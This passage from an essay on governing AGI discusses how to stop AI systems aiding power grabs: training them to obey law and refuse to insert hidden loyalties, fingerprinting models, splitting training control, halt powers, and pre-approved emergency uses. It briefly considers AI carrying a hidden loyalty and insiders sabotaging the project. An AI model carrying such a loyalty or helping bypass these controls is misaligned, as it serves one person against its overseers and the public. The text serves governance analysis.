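None of these features would help much if the AI itself served one person. *AI-enabled coups* recommends training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a hidden loyalty. Different teams would control different stages of training, and more than one person would review the code. A digital fingerprint, a short string calculated from the finished model, would reveal any later change but not a loyalty that was already there.

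If this training worked, an AI system might refuse more reliably than the officers and clerks it replaced, because nobody could threaten its family or offer it a promotion.

Many of the steps leaders have taken to gain sole power were legal. A Roman assembly voted the triumvirs their powers, and China's legislature removed the presidential term limit by the proper procedure. An AI that obeyed the law would have accepted both. In other cases the law was in dispute. In October 1991 half of Yugoslavia's presidency claimed to act for the whole, and an AI commanding the army would have had to decide whether that claim was valid. *AI-enabled coups* acknowledges that it is unclear how AI should interpret the law when people make contradictory claims about it.

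The charter of an AGI body could reduce this problem by specifying who may give which orders and what the AI should do in a dispute. The safest default is probably for the AI to continue only with what all the claimants accept. Forethought's draft treaty would also require a two-thirds vote on the limits to the AI's rules, and it gives the example of a ban on loyalty to any single country or person.

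### Is shared consent too slow?

The oldest objection to a plural executive is that it cannot act quickly. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court repeated Alexander Hamilton's view that dividing executive power reduces "activity, secrecy, and dispatch" and makes it hard to know whom to blame. A body that controls AGI might have only minutes to respond to a cyberattack or a dangerous model.

One member can be allowed to stop an action even if starting it requires the approval of several. Hastings-Woodhouse lets a junior technician halt a training run but requires a supermajority to resume it. Toyota has long used a similar rule in its factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

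Letting one person stop the system also creates risks. A member could use that power to extract concessions, and a foreign agent on the staff could use it to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some risk of sabotage because senior people would review a halt within about an hour. The power is safe only if no member has private access to a comparable AI. Such a member would be harder to deal with, since halting the shared system could leave everyone else without one.

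The reply also does not cover emergencies in which the AI has to act, for instance to repair a power grid during an attack. For these, the members could approve a short list of defensive uses in advance, each with a time limit and a record that all members can see. The list would have to exclude anything the members could not later undo, such as changing who holds the keys.
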